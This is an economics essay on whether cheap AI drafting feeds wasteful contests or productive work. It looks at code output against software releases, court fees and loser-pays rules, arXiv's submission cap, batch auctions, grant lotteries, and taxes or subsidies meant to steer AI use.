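In the survey by Bick and colleagues, AI adoption was highest in management, business, finance and computing occupations and lowest in personal services. In most occupations, fewer than half of workers used AI. The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of workers, and its 2026 AI supplement covers which parts of the business use AI, according to TechInformed. Some of its results count every firm equally, regardless of size.

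OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports how many people at its business customers use Codex, its agent for coding and other work. After February 2026, the number of users grew 108-fold in legal departments, 41-fold in sales and 26-fold in marketing, but only 5-fold in engineering. OpenAI first built Codex for programmers, so the other departments probably started with far fewer users. For example, if 100 lawyers and 100,000 engineers had used it in February, 10,800 lawyers and 500,000 engineers would use it now, and engineering would have gained about 37 times as many users as legal.

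Nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, but use grew faster among researchers than among legal staff. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, while the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. Other companies may differ, because an AI laboratory has unusual reasons to use computing power for research. Token counts also don't measure whether anyone needed the text.

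Investment is a guide to the private return, because sellers build products where they expect customers to pay. TechRadar's *OpenAI and Anthropic are battling to conquer the AI market* describes both companies seeking customers in finance and law. Scientists also use AI. Anthropic examined 207,049 research sessions and found that 33.7 per cent were data analysis, which takes an estimated 27.6 per cent of researchers' time (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026)). The scientists it surveyed ranked coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than analysis. So even in plainly productive work, people may be using AI most for the steps it does well and less for the ones that limit discovery.

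### More code but few more releases

Software offers the best evidence on how activity turns into results. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

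| What they counted | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposed changes, ready for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have adopted them just as they were getting busier. Demirer and colleagues found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption, when the two groups followed similar trends.

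The study also looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores. More new apps have been released since mid-2025, especially on Apple's store, but the total use of new apps in their first three months, judged from ratings or downloads, has not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps attract hardly any users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

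Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. People still have to review changes, decide what to release and support it afterwards. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next step, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. As an illustration, suppose the two matter equally and the amount of human effort stays fixed. Final output is then

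*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½)^(−1/3),

where *X* is AI's output and both start at 1. Doubling *X* raises *Y* by 21 per cent, and multiplying *X* by ten raises it by 26 per cent. Beyond that, even unlimited code would add almost nothing.

In an arms race, effort also rises steeply while results hardly change, but there the rivals make each other work harder. A developer whose extra code never becomes a release wastes some computing power without making anyone else work harder. The main exceptions are code that strangers must review, as in volunteer-run projects, and apps that copy a popular one to take its users. Copying may still help users if the new app is better or cheaper.

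The effect of a review bottleneck also depends on who is delayed. A company whose own engineers can't keep up with reviewing bears the delay itself and can tell its staff to submit less, but people who file in an overloaded court can mostly ignore the delay they cause others.

### What stays scarce

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. They argue that AI is reducing the cost of execution, meaning any task whose result can be measured, to little more than the cost of computing power, while verification stays expensive because it depends on people's time and experience. They call the widening difference between what AI can do and what people can afford to check the "measurability gap".

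Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Code, sales and contracts per employee rose as staff adopted the tools. But even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Few companies use AI this heavily.

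Catalini and colleagues warn that firms will often skip checking AI's work. Suppose an agent writes inspection reports for $1 each and an engineer charges $100 to check one. Two reports in a hundred contain a serious error, which costs $10,000, but only $3,000 of that falls on the firm. Checking a report would save the firm $60 on average, which is less than the engineer's fee, so the firm doesn't check, even though checking would save the firm and everyone else a combined $200 on average. If many firms do this, the economy could become what Catalini and colleagues call hollow, with a great deal of measured output and little of it worth having.

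A hollow economy could be wasteful even if no one were seeking a rent, since the firm in the example isn't trying to take anything. Rent-seeking makes the problem worse because some people gain when the other side has trouble checking, as with discovery requests.

The prediction depends on verification staying difficult. Catalini and colleagues think that using AI to check AI gives false confidence because similar models share blind spots. That objection is weaker for proofs that a simple program can check, such as those Claude has written for software libraries. It is stronger for questions that need evidence from the world, such as whether a dismissed worker's account is true. So verification may become easy in much of software and mathematics but stay difficult in many of the disputes where people seek rents.

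### Measuring one activity at a time

No total is available, but we can take one activity and compare how much its volume, its outcomes, and the work of responding to it have changed since people began using AI for it. Suppose a city used to receive 2,000 appeals against parking fines a year and cancelled 600 fines. Once drivers use AI, they send 10,000 appeals a year and the city cancels 1,400 fines. Staff spend half an hour on each appeal, so their work rises from 1,000 hours to 5,000.

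The extra appeals cancelled 800 fines and took 4,000 staff hours, or five hours per cancelled fine. If an hour costs £20, the city spent £100 on every additional £50 refund, which only transfers money from the city to the driver. The spending could be justified if it spares drivers from paying fines they don't owe and if wardens, seeing more of their fines overturned, stop issuing bad ones. In that case appeals, like claims for shop refunds, should fall again after a year or two.

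In software, volume has grown far more than outcomes, with little sign so far of much harm to anyone outside the project, which suggests a bottleneck. In American federal courts, the number of cases without lawyers and the work per case have both grown while plaintiffs' results have barely changed, which looks more like a contest. For hospital billing, researchers would have to count only the time both sides spend on coding, checking and appeals, and leave out insurers' higher payments, which are a transfer.

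Outcomes are the hardest of the three to measure. Overloaded parking staff might cancel fines without reading the appeals, which would raise drivers' success rate even if their cases were no better. As with lawsuits, a city could check this by asking experienced staff to judge a random sample of appeals.

The comparison is worth repeating every year, because a bottleneck can ease. The gains depend on whether AI can also speed up the later steps, according to MIT Sloan's summary of the software study. If software firms learn to review code faster, releases should start to catch up with commits.

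## Which rules make contests less wasteful once filing and arguing are cheap?

A city that gets five times as many parking appeals as before could charge for each one, limit how many a driver may send, decide them by a fixed test that no letter can affect, or find a cheaper way to read them. Courts, research funders and stock exchanges have similar options. All can reduce waste, but some fall hardest on people with good claims and little money.

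### Filing fees

AI has made drafting almost free, but a court can charge a fee to limit filings, as the cost of drafting used to. In the earlier two-sided contest for a prize of 100, each side files 25 pages when a page costs 1. The parties spend 50 in total, and the court spends another 50 on reading. If the court charges 9 a page, each page costs the parties 10 and each side files only 2.5. The parties still spend 50, but 45 of it goes to the court, which can use it to pay staff. The total cost of drafting and reading falls from 100 to 10.

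Fees also deter people with small claims or little money. Until 2013, according to the UK Supreme Court, British workers could take an employer to an employment tribunal for free. The government then introduced fees of £160 to £1,200, and the number of claims fell by up to 70 per cent, according to New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017). The fees were meant partly to deter weak claims, but a smaller share of claims succeeded after they came in, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Quashes Employment Tribunal Fees*. The Supreme Court struck the fees down in 2017. *Unison, Regina (on The Application of) v Lord Chancellor* quotes its finding that the fall in claims was "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have found the fees unaffordable.

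A fee that takes little account of a claim's size can easily deter strong small claims but not weak large ones. Leaving aside any refund, a worker with a 90 per cent chance of winning £150 in holiday pay expects £135 and won't pay a £160 fee. Someone with a 5 per cent chance of winning £30,000 expects £1,500 and will pay a £1,200 fee.

A deposit that claimants lose only if their claim fails would discourage weak claims more than strong ones. With a £200 deposit, someone with a 90 per cent chance of success would lose £20 on average, and someone with a 10 per cent chance would lose £180. But claimants would still need £200 upfront, and the deposit may not deter people whose chatbot has wrongly told them their case is strong.

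The same tribunals, now without fees, are overloaded. Claims rose by 39 per cent in a year, and the backlog of individual claims grew by 55 per cent to 64,000 in the year to March 2026 (Scottish Legal News, *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*). Judges there think AI is adding to the volume and complexity of claims, but their evidence is anecdotal (EconoTimes, *Employment Judges Say AI May Complicate Claims as UK Reports Savings*, 2026).

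### Making the loser pay

In most American lawsuits, each side pays its own lawyers. Under the English rule, the loser also pays the winner's. Suppose a trial costs each side £20,000, and a plaintiff has a 25 per cent chance of winning £100,000. If each side pays its own costs, the plaintiff expects to gain £5,000 and sues. Under the English rule, the plaintiff has a 75 per cent chance of paying £40,000, so expects to lose £5,000 and does not sue. The rule also helps people with small but strong claims. A plaintiff with an 80 per cent chance of winning £15,000 would expect to lose £8,000 if each side paid its own costs, but to gain £4,000 under the English rule.

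Economic theory also predicts that fewer disputes will settle under the English rule and that the parties will spend more on those that go on, according to Helmers, Lefouili and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Fee Shifting on Litigation*. The contest model gives an idea of how much more, although this calculation is not in their study. If the loser refunds a fraction *s* of the winner's costs and *r* = 1, two equal rivals each spend

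*V* / (4(1 − *s*)).

When two sides compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 if there is no refund and 50 if the loser refunds half of the winner's spending, so a half refund uses up the whole prize. The refund encourages each side to spend more because doing so raises the chance that the other side will have to pay for part of it. The price of a page doesn't affect these amounts, so cheap AI doesn't reduce the incentive to spend.

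A loser-pays rule is also hard on people who use AI instead of a lawyer, because they have few costs to recover if they win but must pay the other side's lawyers if they lose. A tenant might give up a good claim for a $300 deposit rather than risk a $5,000 bill, while a person with no assets can ignore the risk.

One compromise is to cap the legal costs that a winner can recover from the loser. An English court for smaller intellectual property cases introduced a £50,000 cap in October 2010, while the High Court had none. Helmers and colleagues compared more than 2,000 case files from the two courts. Patent filings at the smaller court rose by about 65 per cent relative to the High Court. Larger plaintiffs spent less, while smaller ones settled more often and won less often. The results for smaller plaintiffs may mean that the cap drew in weaker cases by making it cheaper to lose. The findings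 on spending and outcomes are less certain, because the smaller court had only 15 suitable patent cases before the cap and 52 after it.

Florida applied the English rule to medical malpractice claims from 1980 to 1985. *Litigation and Settlement under the English and American Rules* (Hughes and Snyder, 1995) found that plaintiffs won more trials and received larger awards and settlements, according to the summary in *Estimating the Effects of the English Rule on Litigation Outcomes* (Helland and Yoon, 2014). This could simply mean that patients with weak claims dropped out, but Helland and Yoon allow for such changes in the mix of cases and still find that settlements grew.

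### Limiting how much each person may submit

Unlike a fee, a cap on submissions doesn't favour people with money. arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, introduced one on 1 October 2026. Each person may now submit up to two papers a month and have up to three under consideration at once. Many of the papers are productive work, so the main problem is congestion for the volunteers who check them. Submissions nearly doubled from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the 2026 batch led to almost 9,000 support tickets (Boboris 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many poor papers and take up much of the volunteers' time, which can delay other people's papers by days or weeks.

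arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the cap (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The cap may still have helped, since nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it, but it affects only the heaviest submitters. If 30,000 people sent one paper each and 1,000 people sent ten, a cap of two would cut the total from 40,000 to 32,000, provided the prolific authors could not find someone else to submit the rest. Many can, because the limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out.

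Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to volunteers' time, when researchers with AI tools can now get from one question to the next in days. Rejected papers count towards the cap too, which seems harsh but gives authors a reason to send their best work. Since May, arXiv has also threatened authors with a one-year ban for careless AI-written papers. A ban works like a deposit that only careless authors lose, but it doesn't exclude people with low incomes.

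A court could not copy the two-a-month rule without turning away a tenant whom three landlords had cheated.

### Competing on price instead of speed

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held at short intervals, such as every tenth of a second, to stop traders from racing to trade at out-of-date prices.

In the earlier example, a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when the price on another exchange jumps to £10.02. During each tenth of a second the exchange only collects orders, and the market maker can cancel at any time before the interval ends. If cancelling takes ten millionths of a second, the market maker will be too late only when the jump comes in the last ten-thousandth of the interval.

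Suppose the market maker fails to cancel. All the fast firms have time to bid, so a firm that wants the shares has to outbid the others. The three highest bids, each for 1,000 shares, are £10.015, £10.018 and £10.019. When the interval ends, the exchange sets a single price for everyone. At £10.018 two firms want the shares and there are only enough for one, so the price settles at £10.019. The winner makes £1 instead of £20, and most of the rent goes back to the market maker, so firms have much less reason to pay for faster equipment.

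Some markets have tried something close to this. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in auctions every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The effect of the switch is hard to measure because the pandemic was disrupting share prices at the same time. In Europe, Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market, so firms can keep racing in the continuous one. The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second, which gives it time to update the prices of some waiting orders before a fast trader can trade against them.

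Each exchange also has reasons not to adopt auctions first. Traders who prefer continuous trading can move to a rival, and exchanges earn money by selling fast connections. Short auctions would do little about races to read the news. If auctions run every tenth of a second, and one firm's language model takes five seconds to analyse a company's accounts while another's takes eight, the faster firm can trade in dozens of auctions before its rival is ready. To remove that advantage, the exchange would have to stop trading for perhaps a minute after each announcement, making investors wait.

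### Lotteries among good proposals

Funders can reduce the benefit of polishing proposals by choosing at random among those that are good enough. An applicant who is sure of qualifying for the draw then gains nothing from more rewriting. The British Academy allocates one class of grants this way, and the Swiss National Science Foundation may draw lots when proposals tie at the cut-off, according to *Optimal Large-Contest Design*.

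But that may not reduce total effort. The paper shows that when funders can observe quality well, a quality bar followed by a lottery produces more total effort than any other rule, because it attracts people who would not otherwise have applied. When quality is harder to judge, giving grants to the best performers produces more effort.

Suppose a funder has 100 grants, each worth £50,000 to the winner, and a proposal that meets the standard costs £5,000 to write. If applicants are all alike and anyone may enter, 1,000 people will apply, because each then has a one-in-ten chance of winning and their average winnings equal the £5,000 they spent. Together they spend £5 million, the full value of the grants. If AI cuts the cost of a proposal to £500, then 10,000 people will apply. They will still spend £5 million in total, and reviewers will have ten times as many proposals to read.

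A lottery therefore works better with a limit on who can apply. If only 1,000 people in the example were eligible, with one proposal each, they would spend £500,000 in total. In 2025, the National Institutes of Health limited each scientist to six applications a year. European funders are under similar pressure. *Optimal Large-Contest Design* reports that applications for the European Research Council's Starting Grants rose by 60.4 per cent in the latest round.

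### Page limits and fixed tests

In the contest for a prize of 100, a limit of 2.5 pages a side would save as much as the fee of 9 a page, without favouring the richer side. But the only sure saving would be the court's reading time, because each side could still generate hundreds of drafts and submit the best 2.5 pages. A complicated case also needs more pages than a simple one.

A limit also has to hold when costs fall. US federal rules require discovery requests for documents to be proportional to the needs of the case. Curl and colleagues warn that judges may allow wider requests as each document becomes cheaper to produce. If a judge considers $50,000 a reasonable cost for a case, a request could cover 50,000 documents at $1 each, or 500,000 at 10 cents each. A fixed limit, such as two years of emails from five people, would not expand as costs fall, but it could exclude important emails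 held by other people.

Fixed tests, such as an agreed blood test cutoff for anaemia claims, go further by making argument irrelevant. But some patients just above the cutoff will be ill enough to deserve the diagnosis, and hospitals will have a reason to repeat the test until a result falls below it.

### Helping the people who decide

If rules can't stop contestants from writing more, adjudicators can try using AI to read faster. More than 60 per cent of American federal judges have used AI at least once, according to a panellist quoted by Saxena, but several judges in San Diego stopped using it after it produced inaccurate information.

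Denning's *Artificial Intelligence, Local Orders, and the Courts* describes a test by Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge. After a voting rights trial, an AI tool summarised the testimony in seconds, with references to the record. His intern took far longer but wrote a more focused summary. Rodriguez also asked the tool to draft findings on one claim, after he had already published his own. The draft was too broad and some of its analysis was superficial. He warned that judges who read such a draft before writing their own may lean on it, and suggested that they could use AI to check an opinion after writing it.

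Judges can also manage cases more actively. Curl and colleagues recommend that American federal judges use two powers they already have. The first is to appoint a neutral expert and have both sides share the bill. If each side would have spent $50,000 on its own expert, sharing one at the same price saves $50,000 in total, but that expert's mistake may decide the case. The second is to appoint a special master, an outsider who can settle arguments over documents before they turn into a series of motions. British employment judges have restated how hard it is to get interim relief, an early order that can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll until the hearing. Dino (2026), in *UK employment tribunals tighten interim relief rules amid AI-driven surge in claims*, reports that they hope to ease the backlog.

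Hiring more judges is the simplest response, but it is expensive. Curl and colleagues cite a rough estimate by the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel that AI will multiply litigation by two to five. Arbel calculates that moving all of America's civil legal aid money, about $2.7 billion, to the federal courts would increase their capacity by at most 30 per cent.

Curl and colleagues also discuss letting AI arbitrate a case if both sides agree. Someone fighting a debt collector's automated lawsuit might prefer a quick decision to years of waiting. Researchers could compare the AI's decisions with those of human judges. Both sides would have to agree freely, but companies often write arbitration into contracts that customers and employees can't negotiate.

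### Would faster decisions bring in more claims?

A long wait discourages people much as a fee does, so shortening it should bring in some claims that people would otherwise have dropped. But faster decisions discourage anyone who profits from delay. In the earlier planning example, an objection that takes three months to decide costs the developer £15,000 in interest. If officers could decide it in a week, it would cost about £1,200, and people who object only to delay the building would have less reason to do so. A defendant who can get a baseless claim dismissed in a week also has less reason to pay the plaintiff to drop it.

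Long waits do not seem to be what limits claims to British employment tribunals at present. In the latest figures, new claims rose by 28 per cent even as the tribunals closed 6 per cent fewer cases, leaving a record 70,000 open (Young, 2026, *Employment tribunal backlog hits record 70,000 single claims*). If waits are not limiting claims, deciding cases faster would probably clear more of them than it attracted, though nobody has tested this.

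If a court relied on a commercial AI model to decide cases, either side could buy the same model and rewrite its brief until the model ruled in its favour. Extra effort would then affect the result more than it does with a human judge, and contest theory predicts that the parties would spend more.

### When equal access to AI helps

Giving both sides better tools does the most good when one side had none. Curl and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of defendants in American debt collection cases lose by default because they don't respond, although many of the suits have no merit and responding isn't complicated. New York created a tick-box form for responding, but it asks whether the defendant wants to invoke "laches", a legal term for waiting too long to sue. The nonprofit Upsolve trained volunteers to explain the form, and went to court because their help might count as practising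 law without a licence. A federal judge sided with Upsolve, but an appeals court overturned the ruling. An AI tool that explained the form would face the same legal uncertainty.

Curl and colleagues therefore want clearer rules on who may give legal help. Arizona relaxed its limits on who may own a law firm, and the number of businesses authorised under its new rules grew from 19 in 2022 to 136 in 2025. Utah ran a similar experiment and received only 20 complaints in total, but it later tightened its requirements, and the number of authorised businesses there fell from 39 to 11.

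Courts can also use AI to protect people who never respond to debt lawsuits. Before a judge signs the order, a program could check the collector's papers for errors like those in the Los Angeles default judgments. The debtor would not need to know the program existed.

Where both sides already have lawyers, equal access to AI mostly restores the old balance. Curl and colleagues cite a 2017 survey in which patent cases worth less than $1 million typically cost about $500,000 a side. Neutral experts, short filings and limits on documents would help more in these cases than cheaper drafting.

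The same rule can therefore help in one kind of case and do harm in the other. A $400 fee hardly matters to two companies in a patent dispute, but it could stop a debtor from answering a $600 claim. A court could charge a fee to companies that file thousands of suits a year and let individuals respond for free.

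## Can taxes, property rules and public spending steer AI toward productive work?

Fees, page limits and lotteries fix one contest at a time, and every court or funder has to design its own. A government can also act on the whole economy, by taxing work that harms others, removing the rents people fight over, or paying more for productive work. Officials need different knowledge for each policy. To tax rent-seeking, they need to be able to recognise it. To abolish a permit, they only need to know what it protects. To offer a prize for productive work, they need to know what they want and how to check that they got it.

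### Taxing careers by their effect on others

If a factory does $10 of damage to its neighbours for every tonne it makes, a tax of $10 a tonne gives the owner a reason to take the damage into account. Lockwood and colleagues apply this idea to careers, using their estimates of how much each occupation benefits or harms everyone else.

A simplified version of the problem compares two groups of top earners. People in law and finance make up 18 per cent of top earners and cost others an average of 24 cents per dollar they earn. Engineers, researchers and teachers make up 8 per cent and bring others $2.67 per dollar. If nobody could change occupation, the best tax rate at each income level would equal the average harm done per dollar earned there. Top earners bring others an average benefit of 17 cents per dollar, so the best policy for them would be a 17 per cent subsidy.

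But people can change occupation. In the same example, someone who could earn $470,000 in law or finance would earn about $100,000 in the other group. Switching would cost that person $370,000 in income and make other people about $380,000 better off, so a tax that reflected the benefit to others would take 103 per cent of the difference in income. Weighing both effects gives a top rate of 24 per cent. The full model, with a dozen occupations, gives 37 per cent on income above $1 million and slightly negative rates below $100,000.

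An income tax changes people's choice of career because it reduces their pay but not their enjoyment of the work. Suppose a graduate can earn $200,000 as a trader or $100,000 in a laboratory, and values the enjoyment of laboratory work at another $70,000. Without a tax, trading is worth more to the graduate, at $200,000 against $170,000. With a 40 per cent tax, the laboratory job is worth more, at $130,000 against $120,000.

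The effect is small, though, because a general income tax takes the same share from a surgeon and a trader with the same income. In the full model, the best income tax cuts finance's share of skilled workers only from 5.7 to 5.3 per cent and raises research's share from 5.9 to 6.2 per cent. It makes people 1.2 per cent better off than no income tax would. The best top rate is also uncertain. It falls to 24 per cent if research benefits others much less than the main estimate assumes, and rises to 60 per cent if managers' high pay comes largely at other people's expense.

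### Taxing machine time

A profit tax can affect how rented AI is used only through the people who choose its jobs, because AI, unlike a human worker, doesn't accept lower pay for work it enjoys. Suppose an hour of AI costs $1 and can earn $3 by recovering a disputed bill or $2 by testing a design. A 40 per cent tax on profit cuts the gains from $2 and $1 to $1.20 and 60 cents. Both jobs are still worth doing, and recovering the bill still pays better. But the difference between them falls from $1 to 60 cents, so people who would rather test designs give up less money by doing so.

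A tax on machine time would have more effect. In the two-sided contest for a prize of $100, each side spends $25 whatever an hour costs. If the government doubles the price of an hour from $1 to $2, the sides buy 25 hours between them instead of 50, and $25 of their spending goes to the treasury instead of using up computing power. But the tax would also stop useful jobs. If a one-hour job is worth $1.50, nobody will pay $2 for it, and society loses the 50 cents by which the job's value exceeds its $1 cost. The $25 saved in one dispute would offset 50 such losses. If the lost jobs were research that benefited others as much as Lockwood and colleagues' highest estimate implies, it would offset fewer than three.

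Falling prices change this calculation. If the price of a given task falls 13-fold a year, a tax that doubles it only sets prices back about three months. A laboratory that can't afford a project because of the tax could afford it three months later, while the tax would keep diverting half the spending on contests. The tax would have to be a percentage of the price, because a fixed $1 an hour would soon be many times the hourly price.

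Taxing rent-seeking at a higher rate would avoid penalising laboratories, but the tax office would have to know what each hour of AI use was for, and records seldom show this. People would also relabel their work. Lockwood and colleagues raise the same concern about taxes on particular professions. A bank facing such a tax could call its traders researchers.

### When the same person does both kinds of work

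*Optimal Taxation with Rent-Seeking* (Casey Rothschild and Florian Scheuer, 2016) studies how a government should tax people when it can see their total income but not how much of it comes from rent-seeking. Rothschild and Scheuer point out that a costly trial may be the only way to find out whether a lawyer's work was useful, and that even a trial is unreliable.

They use Lockwood and colleagues' figures for law and finance, which together imply that each dollar earned there costs others 25 cents. So if the government could identify rent-seeking income, it should tax that income at 25 per cent. Because it can't, the best tax depends on who bears the cost. The table shows the top tax rates they calculate, leaving aside any wish to reduce inequality.

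| Who bears the cost of rent-seeking | Best top tax rate |
|---|---|
| Only other rent-seekers | 15.9% |
| Both, but rent-seekers twice as much | 18.8% |
| Both equally | 26.4% |
| Both, but productive workers twice as much | 29.6% |
| Only productive workers | 31.0% |

Suppose ten people compete for a fixed pot of $100 and get $10 each. If a tax drives out two of them, the other eight get $12.50 each, which tempts productive workers to join. This partly offsets the tax's effect, so the best tax rate is low. When rent-seekers take from productive workers instead, driving out some rent-seekers makes productive work pay better, so the tax does more good than its direct effect alone.

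An earlier version, Rothschild and Scheuer (2011), concluded that the optimal top tax rate might be modest even if everyone at the top were an unproductive rent-seeker. A low tax keeps them competing hard with each other, which makes rent-seeking less attractive to everyone else.

Rothschild and Scheuer find that the gap between the best tax and the simple 25 per cent grows when people can move more easily between productive work and rent-seeking. Their model is about people, but firms can switch a rented AI model from writing lawsuits to testing designs in seconds, so the gap may be wider for AI. A government would therefore need to know how much harm rent-seeking does, who bears it, and how readily firms switch. Rothschild and Scheuer say that little or nothing is known about who bears it, and advise caution about using income tax to discourage rent-seeking.

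Finer categories would help. Lockwood and colleagues suggest separating spending on litigation from spending on legal compliance, since litigation is more like an arms race. Contested cases are easy to identify because they end up in court, so taxing them would amount to a filing fee, with the same drawbacks.

### Removing the prize

A government doesn't need to identify rent-seekers if it can remove or shrink the prize they are after. If it cuts the prize in the two-sided contest from $100 to $40, the two sides' total spending falls from $50 to $20 and stays at $20 however cheap AI becomes.

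The simplest case is a permit whose only effect is to limit competition, like many of the import licences that Krueger studied. If a government abolishes the limit, nobody has a reason to lobby for a permit. When a permit covers something truly scarce, the government can sell the permit to the highest bidder.

Governments can reduce rent-seeking by auctioning valuable rights instead of giving them away, as the United States did with radio frequencies. In the 1980s, the Federal Communications Commission gave away many of the first mobile phone licences by lottery. Entering was cheap, the licences were valuable, and the commission received nearly 400,000 applications. Congress authorised auctions in 1993. In the first big auction of mobile licences, which ended in 1995, 30 bidders competed for 99 licences, and the licences sold for about $7 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the auctioned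 licences covered larger areas and bidders had to pay a deposit. But the auction turned most of the rent into public money, so there was little to gain from simply applying. Firms still lobby over who may bid and on what terms. AI would probably increase the number of applications to an open lottery.

Simpler billing codes can also reduce the reward for rent-seeking. In the earlier example, an insurer paid a hospital $9,000 for an ordinary birth and $12,000 for one with a complication. If one birth in five has a complication, the insurer could pay $9,600 for every birth and spend the same. Hospitals would gain nothing by searching records for another diagnosis. But a hospital where two births in five had complications would receive an average of $600 less per birth than before, and might start turning away difficult cases. Paying $9,300 for an ordinary birth and $10,800 for one with a complication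 would halve the reward for an extra diagnosis and cut that hospital's loss to $300 a birth. Tax codes involve the same trade-off, since each special rate that suits an unusual business also gives other businesses a reason to claim they qualify.

Clearer property rights remove the fight over who owns what. The workshop and its neighbour would spend $1,250 arguing over whether the law favours noise or quiet, and 1,000 such pairs would spend $1.25 million. A law that set quiet hours for everyone would settle all these cases at once, although workshops and residents might lobby over it first. Quiet hours wouldn't suit every street, but neighbours could then use cheap AI agents to bargain for a better arrangement.

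Some permits and exceptions are useful. An inspector with discretion over factory waste can account for an unusually fragile river, which a fixed limit can't do. AI strengthens the case for fixed rules by making exceptions easier to argue for, but officials still have to know what they would lose by giving up the exceptions.

### Paying for productive work

The largest gains in Lockwood and colleagues' calculations come from a subsidy for research alone. In one version, the best subsidy adds $3.92 to every dollar a researcher earns, draws 45 per cent of skilled workers into research, and leaves people 37 per cent better off than with no tax or subsidy. In another version, where extra research benefits others less and less, the best subsidy is only $1.20 per dollar, yet people end up about twice as well off. Lockwood and colleagues warn against relying on these figures, which assume changes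 far beyond anything governments have tried. Still, the results suggest that paying for useful work can achieve much more than an income tax.

A government could steer AI toward productive work by paying for results. It could offer a prize to the first team that solves a problem, or promise to buy a fixed quantity of any product that meets a standard. It wouldn't have to choose a research method or know who is using AI, but it would have to check the results. This works best when checking is easy, as with machine-checked proofs that widely used software is free of certain flaws. If checking a result takes an expert a day, cheap AI will produce entries faster than the government can judge them.

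Glode and Ordoñez warn that subsidies for creating can backfire by giving rivals more to take. A government can reduce that risk by requiring prize winners to publish their results for anyone to use. Rivals then can't sue for a share of the profits from owning the results, though they may still claim that the winner infringed an older patent. Competitors can still fight over the prize money, but it doesn't grow as more people use the invention. In a lottery contest, where each team's chance of winning is its share of total spending, ten equal teams would together spend 90 per cent of the prize. Whether that is wasteful depends on how useful the losers' work is to others. If the government promises to buy from every supplier who meets the standard, fewer teams end up with nothing.

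Governments could also provide computing power for science, but the result depends on who receives it. In Glode and Ordoñez's example, each firm has 25 units of resources and, when *φ* is 0.5, puts 12 into taking and 13 into creating. Suppose the government gives each firm 10 more units that it must use for creating. Extending their calculation shows that each firm would want to put 17 of its 35 units into taking. It can do that by using the government's units for creating and moving five of its own from creating to taking, so the condition has no effect. A university laboratory with no legal team and no rivals to sue has much less opportunity to make this switch.

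Computing power may not be the bottleneck in science, just as writing code was not the bottleneck in software releases. If a project is limited by clinical trials or laboratory staff, the government would get more for its money by funding those.

### Who would write the rules?

All these reforms take money from people who will notice the loss. Suppose an exemption in a tax law saves 50 firms $200,000 each and costs 20 million taxpayers 50 cents each. The firms will fight to keep it, but no taxpayer has reason to spend an hour opposing it. With AI, a small consumer group could search an entire tax code for such exemptions, but the firms can use the same AI to defend them and to draft requests for new ones.

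In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a worst case in which AI companies win exemptions from regulation. He expects governments that fear falling behind China, and that need growth to pay for pensions and health care, to excuse these companies from rules on land use, energy, intellectual property and data protection. With lighter regulation and government backing, the companies could buy up their suppliers and customers, moving more of the economy into the exempt sector, and spend the profits on lobbying, donations and persuasion. If AI also replaced many workers, income tax revenue would fall just as more people needed welfare, and the government would have to strike a deal with the AI companies to make up the shortfall.

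Carvalho proposes three remedies. The first is for competition regulators to look at how much of the economy one person or company controls, as well as market shares. For example, someone might own 51 per cent of a company that owns 51 per cent of ten others, each of which owns 51 per cent of ten more. If each of the three layers is worth $100 billion, that person controls companies worth $300 billion while being entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits.

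The second is to choose some legislators and minor officials by lot, so that companies could not fund their election campaigns or court them for years in advance. Carvalho accepts that they would be less expert and less accountable, and legislators who know little about a subject may rely more on lobbyists for information. The third is for democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that American companies can't cut off their access.

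Carvalho calls his scenario speculative, and he wrote it to explore an unlikely extreme. He says it is less likely if advanced AI is cheap to build, because many companies could then sell it. The price of a given level of performance has fallen rapidly, which supports this possibility. But he adds that large profits might instead go to companies that build products on top of the models, and those companies could also buy influence.

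In *The Intelligence Curse*, Luke Drago argues that states build schools, roads and courts because productive citizens pay taxes, and because citizens can vote rulers out or revolt. States that live off oil have less reason to do this, which is one explanation for the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to grow more slowly and have more poverty. Drago argues that if AI did most of the work, governments and companies would earn their money from machines and stop investing in people.

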